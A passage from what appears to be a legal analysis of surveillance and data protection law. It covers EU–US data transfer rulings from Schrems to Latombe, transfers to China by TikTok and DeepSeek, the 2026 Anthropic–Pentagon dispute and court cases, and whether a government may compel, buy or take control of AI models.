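The Apple order would be a good test of *Podchasov* if it reached Strasbourg. Britain could answer the finding about the essence of the right to private life by pointing to its warrants and judicial commissioners. The finding on encryption would be harder to answer, because the Russian duty failed because of its effect on uninvolved users, which British safeguards do not address. This narrower finding may be more useful to companies and their customers than the one about the essence of the right.

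### An order to make an assistant report its users

Suppose a government orders the makers of AI assistants to use their models to check conversations for signs of extremism, and to send the security service the name and conversation of any user who shows them.

American companies that find child abuse material must already report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received for user data. Anthropic sent 15,079 (Anthropic, 2026), most of them after software matched an uploaded file to known material, and 2,018 after a classifier recognised material nobody had catalogued. Few people object to this, partly because the material is illegal in itself and a match is easy to check. Signs of extremism, by contrast, are a matter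 of opinion, and a government can change what it counts as extreme with little change to the software.

Governments can make a serious case for extending reporting to planned violence. In February 2026 a gunman killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI has confirmed that it had banned an account linked to the attacker for violent content the previous June, and the provincial government and victims' families are suing the company for negligence. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires online services that host users' content to tell the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it does not require them to search for such information. Article 8 forbids states from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store or to search for illegal activity. Anthropic publishes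 reports under the act for some features of its chatbot, so it accepts that the act covers at least those. It is less clear whether ordinary conversations with an assistant count as hosted content, and the ban on general monitoring may protect them only if they do.

Data protection law would apply in any case, since the order places a duty on a private company. The Court of Justice's 2020 ruling on the French algorithms is a closer precedent than *Privacy International*, because the agency would receive only the flagged conversations. The government would therefore at least have to meet the conditions set in that ruling. But the French software was not meant to read messages, and an assistant reads everything, so the rule against general access to content would also be an obstacle. The government would reply that its officials see only what the model flags, but this is a weak answer because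 the French ruling treated the scan itself as the intrusion. Still, the Court has never ruled on machine reading of content, and the government's argument might persuade some judges.

The European Convention on Human Rights would probably give less protection. The stronger part of *Podchasov* concerns weakening encryption, which the assistant need not do, so that part would not apply directly. A state with independent authorisation and good supervision could also argue that it had the safeguards Russia lacked.

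In the United States, Section 702 would not support an order to search every user's conversations, because analysts must choose each target individually. A new statute could try to authorize one, but a company compelled to search them would probably be acting as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then require a warrant to search Americans' conversations. This is one reason the law on child abuse material requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the Fourth Amendment, so an American order covering only them would face far fewer legal obstacles in the United States.

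An order to report on one named suspect is much easier to justify, and a judge on either continent could probably approve it. A US appeals court considered a similar request in 2003, when the FBI wanted to listen to people in a car through its built-in emergency assistance system. The court refused only because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working. An AI assistant can keep helping its user while it reports on him, so the court's reason for refusing would not apply.

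European law also limits governments much less when they merely ask a company to cooperate. A company that agrees to report its users still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, but there is no order for a court to annul. Even when there is an order, users are unlikely to learn of it. A change to an assistant's hidden instructions leaves no trace that a customer could find, and OpenAI's promise to notify users before disclosing their data does not apply where the law forbids notification. Unless a regulator discovers the arrangement in an inspection, the company is the only party outside government that knows there is anything to challenge, and it has to decide whether to go to court, as Apple did.

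## Judging foreign surveillance through data transfer rules

European judges can stop companies in Europe from sending personal data to a foreign country, even though they have no authority over its intelligence agencies. Under the GDPR, data may leave the EU only if they stay protected, because otherwise a company could escape the rules by moving its servers abroad. A court applying this rule must therefore ask what the foreign government may do with the data. The Court of Justice has asked this about the United States twice, and both times it annulled the arrangement that allowed the transfers.

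### How data may leave the EU

The simplest way to transfer personal data outside the EU is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects such data well enough. Without one, most exporters use standard contractual clauses, pre-approved by the Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards. The GDPR also has exceptions for necessary transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel abroad, but they do not cover routine outsourcing.

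Intelligence agencies don't sign data transfer contracts, so the contracts don't bind them. The exporter must therefore check whether the law in the destination country lets the recipient comply with the contract. If it doesn't, the exporter can add safeguards, such as encryption with keys that stay in Europe. If those would not help, the exporter must stop the transfers. If it continues them, its national data protection authority must stop them.

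Both routes require protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. *Schrems III*, a brief by the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that the GDPR's article on adequacy doesn't contain this phrase. The Court coined it in 2015 to explain that foreign protection need not be identical, and lawmakers later added it to the GDPR's preamble. How far foreign protection may differ is still unsettled. In 2019 an Advocate General advised the Court to make some allowance for other legal cultures, provided the foreign system has a counterpart to certain minimum safeguards in the Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights.

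### *Schrems I* and the end of Safe Harbour

Safe Harbour, a Commission decision of 2000, allowed transfers to American companies that publicly promised to follow privacy principles. After the Snowden disclosures, Max Schrems asked the Irish data protection commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate because the Commission had already declared the protection adequate. Schrems sued, and the Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision prevented the regulator from investigating.

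In *Schrems* (2015) the Court of Justice held that a regulator must examine such a complaint, but that only the Court itself can declare a Commission decision invalid, which it then did to Safe Harbour. As the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin explains, the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact "ensures" adequate protection through its laws or international commitments, so the judges did not need to examine Safe Harbour's privacy principles. Those principles bound only companies, and national security and law enforcement requirements overrode them.

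The Court also found that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It found that a law giving people no legal means to see, correct or erase their data compromises the essence of the right to judicial protection.

The Court stated these as general rules and did not analyse the American statutes. For the facts, it relied on the Commission's own 2013 reports, which had found that American authorities could access transferred data beyond what was strictly necessary. American officials had objected that PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from internet companies, collected only from chosen targets. The judgment didn't settle that dispute, so it is better evidence of what the Charter forbids than of what the National Security Agency was doing.

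### *Schrems II* and the end of Privacy Shield

In 2016 the Commission replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield. The Irish regulator meanwhile returned to Schrems's complaint and learned that Facebook sent much of its data under standard contractual clauses, according to the summary of the case in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Schrems rewrote his complaint, and a second set of questions reached the Court of Justice in 2018.

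The Court first had to explain why EU law applied to a case involving American national security. *Schrems II and Surveillance* (Irion, 2020) sets out the Court's reasoning. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to the member states, so it does not cover the United States. The case concerned a commercial transfer between two Facebook companies, and the GDPR still covers such a transfer even if a foreign agency might later read the data.

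The judgment, *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd and Maximillian Schrems* (2020), then examined the American rules. It found that Section 702 set no limits on the surveillance power and gave no guarantees to the foreigners it could target. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, let agencies take data in transit to the United States without judicial review and without clear limits on bulk collection. A 2014 directive from President Obama told agencies to respect foreigners' privacy but gave foreigners no rights they could enforce in court. Privacy Shield had added an ombudsperson to handle complaints, but this official had no guaranteed independence from the government and could not issue binding orders to the agencies.

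The Court concluded that the surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy. It annulled Privacy Shield with immediate effect, although more than 5,000 companies relied on it. Irion sees this more as a correction of the Commission than as a punishment for American surveillance, because the Commission had vouched for the United States again although the conditions from 2015 had not been met.

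Standard contractual clauses remained valid because exporters have to check the foreign law and stop transferring data if necessary. Thousands of companies therefore had to assess foreign surveillance law, though few of them employ anyone who could do it. Regulators in Austria, France and Italy objected to websites that sent visitors' data to Google's analytics service. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion and gave it about five months to suspend its transfers. Before the deadline, the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, which allowed Meta to continue them.

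### The 2022 order and the review court

| Arrangement | Adopted | Remedy against US surveillance | What courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | None | Court of Justice annulled it in October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | Ombudsperson without binding powers | Court of Justice annulled it in July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | Complaint to an intelligence official, then to a review court | General Court upheld it in September 2025; appeal pending |

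President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to meet the Court's objections. It uses the EU's vocabulary to limit intelligence collection to what is "necessary" for a priority that officials have validated and "proportionate" to that priority. Agencies may collect in bulk only if targeted collection cannot obtain the information.

A European who suspects US surveillance complains through a national data protection authority. The complaint must allege a violation and say how the complainant thinks the data reached the United States, but need not show that an agency collected them. A civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates. The complainant can then turn to the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Justice Department whose decisions bind the agencies. Its judges come from outside the government and serve fixed, renewable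 terms. The attorney general appoints them after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan body that reviews surveillance programmes, and can dismiss them only for cause.

The complainant receives a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies any surveillance. ICLE correctly answers critics that this reply is not the judgment itself, and that the judges can give the agencies orders the complainant never sees. But if complainants can't find out whether they won, outsiders can hardly judge whether the court works.

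On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework, an adequacy decision for American companies that certify they follow its principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these commitments. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026.

The order still permits bulk collection. The Commission defended this by arguing that agencies may collect in bulk only outside the United States, and that collection from the companies that receive European data must be targeted. But data cross cables on their way to those companies, and collection in transit was one of the Court's objections in 2020. The Commission also distinguished bulk collection, which has limits and safeguards, from the "generalised and indiscriminate" kind. ICLE concedes that this may look like an unnatural reading, since bulk collection can involve no search terms. It sees a possible precedent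 in a ruling that let national courts order a platform to check everyone's posts for copies of an unlawful one. The comparison is weak because the platform was searching for specific, known content.

### The *Latombe* judgment

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the new decision. He sued in his own name, as a user of online services that send his data to the United States. On 3 September 2025 the court dismissed his case without first deciding whether he was entitled to bring it.

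The General Court assessed the review court's independence by looking at the guarantees, not at who had created them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble?* (2025), a law firm's summary, the review court could therefore rest on an executive order and a regulation instead of an act of Congress. The attorney general needs a valid reason to dismiss one of its judges, and neither he nor the agencies may improperly influence the judges' work. The General Court added that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or repeal its decision if the law changes.

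Latombe also argued that a court or independent authority should have to approve bulk collection beforehand. According to the press release *Protection des données* (2025), the General Court held that *Schrems II* does not require prior approval and that later review by the Data Protection Review Court is enough. The judges did not apply *La Quadrature du Net* and *Big Brother Watch* because those cases concerned different contexts and stages of surveillance (Pingen and Wahl, *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, 2025).

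This reasoning can be challenged. Britain lost *Big Brother Watch* partly because a minister, rather than an independent body, approved its bulk warrants. If essential equivalence includes the European Convention's minimum requirements, the United States should arguably need some independent approval too. Later review is also a poor substitute for prior approval when it depends on people complaining about surveillance they can't see.

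Latombe also complained about the lack of a general American equivalent to Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects people against significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Nash (2025) reports in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the judges found the gap small, because the GDPR often still applies to the company concerned and American laws cover areas such as credit, housing and employment. Latombe's argument here concerned commercial algorithms, so the ruling does not address what American agencies may do with automated analysis.

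The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider the 2024 law that widened the range of companies subject to Section 702, or anything the second Trump administration had done. *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) calls this a departure from earlier case law, in which the Court of Justice took later developments into account. Nash attributes the difference to procedure. Latombe sued directly for annulment, and in such a case judges ask whether a decision was lawful when the institution adopted it, whereas the two *Schrems* cases came through a national court. If Nash is right, judges could consider everything that has happened since 2023 in a new case that came through a national court.

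Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds: the review court's independence, its legal basis, the lack of prior approval, and the president's power to secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection. ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026) reports that Microsoft has joined the case on the Commission's side. The appeal was still pending in November 2026. The Court of Justice could find that Latombe had no right to sue, which would leave the substance undecided.

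### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Congress had allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the European Commission had cited that protection in its adequacy decision. EU law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. On 31 July the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, sent the European Commission a letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), asking it to assess closely whether the ruling affects the Framework.

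Schrems's campaign group, noyb, had already gone further. In *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), a letter sent the day after the ruling, Schrems asked the Commission to plan an orderly repeal and announced a court challenge. He argued that the ruling also ends the independence of the review court and the oversight board, because if Congress cannot make an executive body independent, a president cannot do so by internal order.

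Christakis, Propp and Swire argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the mechanism survives because the ruling limits what Congress may impose on a president, whereas the review court rests on limits the executive branch has placed on itself. The Supreme Court held in the Watergate litigation that the executive must obey its own regulations while they remain in force. The majority in *Slaughter* also left open how far the law may protect adjudicators from removal, and it left in place older precedents that allow such protection for lower-ranking officers.

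Christakis and colleagues have defended this design since 2022 and take the General Court's findings as given. Their reading of *Slaughter* is nevertheless more convincing than noyb's, but it does not answer noyb's older objection that a president can withdraw a limit he has placed on himself. They reply that the Justice Department could repeal its regulation only through a public, reasoned procedure. The executive order has no such protection, and Nash notes that a president could revoke it at any time. Revocation would at least be public, so the Commission could respond. ICLE cites a more worrying possibility, raised by the lawyer Ashley Gorski, that a president could overrule the review court in secret because the court does not publish its opinions.

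According to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026), officials on both sides played down the ruling at a conference in November 2026. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said that the FTC was still obliged to enforce companies' promises and that few complaints would reach it. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the Framework and that the Commission was still assessing it. Greenstein's answer addresses ordinary enforcement, but the FTC's independence matters in the unusual case when a president wants it to leave a friendly company alone. Schrems's lawyers were drafting their challenge but had not yet filed it.

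The effect of a ruling against the Framework would depend on which half the court rejected. If it objected only to supervision by the FTC, companies could switch to standard contractual clauses, which rely on European regulators instead. Christakis and colleagues point out that Executive Order 14086 also protects data sent under those clauses. If the court found the limits on surveillance or the review court inadequate, the clauses would have the same defect and most routine transfers would lose their legal basis.

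President Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members early in 2025. Lewis Silkin said that September that the board had a quorum again, but Nash wrote two months later that it had none and was unlikely to be able to open new investigations. Allioui's account from October supports Nash. The General Court had relied on the board for oversight and as a bipartisan check on the appointment of judges. *Slaughter* makes it harder for the dismissed members to win their places back unless judges treat the board as a purely investigative body, a possibility that Christakis and colleagues say the ruling leaves open.

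### TikTok, DeepSeek and transfers to China

The European Commission has never adopted an adequacy decision for China, so companies that transfer personal data there have to assess Chinese surveillance law themselves. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, including €485 million for unlawful transfers to China. TikTok's staff in China could open European users' data remotely, which counts as a transfer under the GDPR even if the data stay on a server elsewhere. TikTok used standard contractual clauses, but in its own assessment it had identified Chinese laws on counter-terrorism, counter-espionage and intelligence that differ materially from EU standards. The regulator found that the company had not shown that its safeguards made up for these differences.

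TikTok announced an appeal and said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data. The regulator did not need proof of such a request, because the exporter has to show that the protection is sufficient. That is a sensible rule for secret surveillance, where proof of access would rarely surface. TikTok had told the regulator throughout the inquiry that it kept no European data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there. The regulator opened a second inquiry that July.

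Regulators struggled more with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, because it had no establishment in the EU. In January 2025, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it, the Italian authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. In June the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending German users' data to China. The company had ignored a request to comply or withdraw its app, so Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies were left to decide whether to remove it.

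Kamp's legal ground is debatable. In guidelines from 2023, the EU's data protection authorities said that giving your own data directly to a foreign company does not count as a transfer, since there is no exporter. On that view, the transfer rules do not apply when someone in Berlin types a question into DeepSeek's app. The rest of the GDPR does apply, because the company offers its service to people in the EU, but a regulator has to enforce it against a company with no office or assets within its reach.

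### Do foreign states face stricter rules than EU members?

American critics complain that the Court of Justice holds their agencies to rules that it does not apply to European ones. EU law does not apply when a French agency taps a cable with its own equipment, but the Court can annul an adequacy decision because an American agency taps a cable carrying data from France to the United States. Data also flow freely between member states, whatever their agencies do. Hungary lost a surveillance case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2016 and later used Pegasus spyware, yet a French company may send customer records there without checking Hungarian law.

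Irion attributes the difference to the treaties, which leave national security to member states and give the Court no power to review it. Where the Court has that power, as with data retention, she finds that it has been as strict with European governments as with the American one. Member states' agencies also answer to national courts and the European Court of Human Rights. In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the fundamental rights of foreigners abroad.

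She concedes that the European Court of Human Rights is less strict than the GDPR's transfer rules, and that several European countries, like the United States, protect people at home better than foreigners. Her answer therefore explains the double standard more than it refutes it. Since she wrote, the EU Court of Justice's rulings of October 2020 have narrowed the gap, but not for agencies that collect data without going through companies, and the critics have a point about those agencies.

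Irion used Brexit to illustrate the problem, because leaving the EU would subject Britain's national security laws to an EU test from which they had been exempt. Britain passed in June 2021, when the Commission found its data protection adequate, about a month after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against its old interception regime. The *Latombe* judgment is also evidence against the critics' complaint that the EU judges foreign surveillance more strictly than its members' own. The General Court accepted American bulk collection that is reviewed only afterwards, whereas the Court of Justice had set stricter conditions for France's surveillance algorithms.

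### AI run abroad on Europeans' data

A German hospital that uses an American AI service to summarise patients' letters transfers data abroad with every letter it submits. If the provider has joined the Data Privacy Framework, the hospital does not have to examine American surveillance law. If a court annulled the Framework over surveillance, the hospital would have to find its own safeguards, and encryption would not help much. The hospital can encrypt files it only stores abroad and keep the key, but the provider needs readable text to summarise a letter. In recommendations from 2021, the EU's data protection authorities said they could not think of an effective technical measure for cases where a provider needs readable data and its government has excessive powers of access. If the hospital used an AI agent with access to its email, it would send abroad whatever the agent opened.

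The hospital could avoid the transfer by running an open-weight model on its own servers. This would work even with a DeepSeek model, because the regulators object to DeepSeek's app sending data to China, and a downloaded model need not send any data.

Transfer rules have much less effect on a foreign agency that uses AI to analyse data it already holds. The Court set conditions for foreign analysis in its 2017 opinion on sending passenger files to Canada. Fahey (2025), in *The Challenge to EU-US Data flows Before The General Court in Latombe*, suggests that American agencies' growing use of AI to make decisions about individuals may make the *Latombe* judgment outdated, and cites the 2022 ruling on the EU's own passenger directive. The Canadian opinion is probably the better precedent because it concerned a foreign state. A claimant could argue that Executive Order 14086 requires proportionality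 in general but sets no comparable conditions for the models that agencies use.

Even if that argument succeeded, the Court could only stop further transfers. It could not make an American agency delete the data it had already obtained or a model it had trained on them. The Court has influence over the US government because thousands of companies want easy transfers, which is why the United States created a review court for foreigners. The Chinese government has no adequacy decision to lose, so the consequences of its surveillance laws fall on companies such as TikTok.

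## When a government buys or takes control of the AI itself

Data protection law applies when somebody handles personal data. An agency that already holds enough records may need only software from a company, in the form of a language model. It can buy the model or, in some countries, try to order the maker to supply it. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic publicly disputed the terms of such a purchase, and domestic surveillance was one of the two points they could not settle.

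### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

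In autumn 2025, while discussing a wider deployment with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two bans on different grounds. He thought today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, though they might one day be reliable enough. He objected to domestic mass surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and argued that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. He supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence, accepted that the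 military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Pentagon would not let "any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

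Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, raised practical objections. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was willing to grant exceptions one at a time, but Michael said he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to phone the company in real time to ask for an exception. By his account in Fortune (2026), the trouble began after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, when Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same exchange and notes that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. Commanders could still reasonably wonder what would happen if he objected to a later operation.

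The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in a related appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its lawyer Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He holds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

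These are good reasons not to give a supplier a say in military operations, but they are less convincing on surveillance. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, a clause banning it should barely restrict the Pentagon. The Pentagon could answer that "mass surveillance" has no agreed legal definition, so the clause would let a company argue about where it begins. But Michael also complained that Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to "bulk-collect public information on people". Press accounts citing people briefed on the talks describe a similar disagreement at the end, when Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use it on commercial bulk data about Americans, such as location and browsing records. If these accounts are right, the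 two sides were arguing about surveillance that US law allows.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders. No court has decided whether the act can also force a company to remove safeguards from its product. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, since the more the military depends on a product, the more damage its supplier can do by withdrawing it.

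Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

### One designation blocked, the other upheld

Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March rested on two statutes that have to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic brought two cases. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

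She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which describes the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. The government relied entirely on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was in use, and the government did not rebut it. The government's conduct also undermined its claim. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote "I think we are very close here".

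Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to argue for its limits without being punished, but not the limits themselves. As MeriTalk points out, the Pentagon may still drop Claude by lawful means, and by June it had moved about two-thirds of the affected systems to competitors. Lin also did not decide whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which alone hears challenges to designations under a 2018 procurement law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

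The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the statute at issue in California refers to an adversary. The majority held that the designation depends on what a company does, not on its motives. To "deny" the use of a product means to decline to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary by a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. The majority also thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

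The two rulings leave Anthropic free of one designation but subject to the other, so Michael could say after the August ruling that the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request and warned that the ruling would govern every defence contractor in the country. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, quotes their complaint that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full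 court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. At the beginning of December the court had not yet decided on the request.

### Buying what an agency could not demand without a warrant

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, so only US law would limit surveillance, and US law does little to restrict government purchases of personal data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. With a few exceptions, the Stored Communications Act also bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process.

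Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people, much of it from phone apps and online advertising. The Stored Communications Act does not cover most of them, and it allows the companies it does cover to sell records, though not the content of messages, to private buyers, who may resell them. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, but an agency that buys a dataset compels nobody and gets only what any other customer could get. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchases. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

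This position has some logic, because advertisers and foreign intelligence services can buy the same records, so a ban on purchases by American agencies would not make anybody's movements private. But the decision in *Carpenter* rested largely on how much location records reveal about a person, and they reveal just as much when an agency buys them. In a report released in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence similarly found that agencies can now buy information on nearly everyone that they could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. The House of Representatives voted in April 2024 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

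The Pentagon's manual on intelligence about Americans treats information that the public can buy as publicly available, which probably explains why Michael called it "public". The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that its staff had searched Americans' location data only five times in two and a half years, each time with special permission. An agency using a capable AI model could search the same data continuously. The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), says AI makes it trivial to profile millions of Americans.

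### Four cases under European law

Police in the EU have to follow the Law Enforcement Directive however they obtain their data or software. The effect of data protection law is less clear when the customer is an intelligence service.

| What the intelligence service does | Which rules apply | Does it matter whether the model itself is personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a bought model on data it already holds | The European Convention on Human Rights and national law; on the narrow reading, no EU law | Little, because the records are personal data anyway |
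| Buys commercial data | The GDPR for the seller; the Convention and national law for the service | Only if the service trains a model on the data |
| Has a vendor do the analysis | The Convention and national law; probably also the GDPR for the vendor | Yes, if the vendor trains its own model on the files |
| Orders a company to hand over a model or remove its refusals | The GDPR only if the model contains personal data; otherwise the company's own rights | Yes, the GDPR's application depends on it |

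An intelligence service that runs an AI model itself places no duty on a private provider, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. The European Convention on Human Rights still requires a clear basis in law, and a claimant could argue that a statute written for analysts using search terms does not clearly authorise a model that reads every file. The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on this argument. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a related argument about police data mining in 2023, when it treated the analysis of existing files as an intrusion separate from their collection.

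When an intelligence service buys data, the seller is in a much weaker legal position than an American broker. Someone who lets a weather app use their location for advertising has not agreed to let the service buy it. The seller would need a legal ground for that new purpose and would rarely have one. A data protection authority can fine the seller or stop the sale without investigating the service. But it has to learn of the sale first, which is unlikely if the service buys through a front company. The seller may also have no office in the EU. If the sale goes through, only the Convention and national law restrict what the service does with the data.

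A vendor that receives a service's files and returns a list of names handles personal data itself, so the argument for applying the GDPR is stronger than when a company only supplies software. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads the national security exclusion as covering activities of the state, and a contractor is a private company. The government would reply that the contractor is only doing the service's work under its instructions, and that the 2020 judgments concerned companies acting under a legal duty rather than a contract. No judgment settles the point. The government's reply would fail if the vendor also used the files to improve a product it sells to others, because the vendor would then be processing the data for its own purposes.

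European data protection law is weakest when a government takes control of the AI model itself. A government might order a company to hand over a model's weights, the numbers set by training, or to retrain the model so that it stops refusing to profile dissidents. The company could comply with either order without handing over any user's data. It could invoke its right to property under the first protocol to the Convention and, if EU law applied, its freedom to conduct a business under the Charter. These rights belong to the company, so it can give them up in a settlement. The people the government intends to watch would have no data protection claim until somebody used the model on their data. *Podchasov* would not help them much either. Russia lost on decryption because its order weakened security for people who were not under suspicion, whereas removing the refusals from a copy made for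 the government would not expose other customers' messages.

### Can a model be personal data?

If the weights contain personal data, handing them over is processing under the GDPR, and any order to do so has to be necessary and proportionate. The EDPB addressed when weights contain personal data in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the developer has to show that it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about people from it, and very unlikely that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

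Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view that July, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relationships between them. The EDPB's approach seems better, because researchers have made models reproduce names and contact details from their training data. Under that approach, whether a model counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. An intelligence service with the weights and plenty of computing power has far more means of extracting such data than a customer who can only send questions through a website, so its demand for the weights could itself make them personal data in its hands.

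The EDPB's opinion is most useful against models that a state trains on its own records. Under the opinion, a model built to give information about the people in its training data, such as one that recalls a suspect's contacts, cannot be anonymous. It also allows regulators to order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model if milder measures are not enough. Police would have difficulty avoiding this reasoning because the Law Enforcement Directive defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR. That would help decide what happens to a risk model when the location records used to train it must be erased, at least if the model has retained something about individuals. An intelligence service acting alone could still argue that the GDPR does not bind it.

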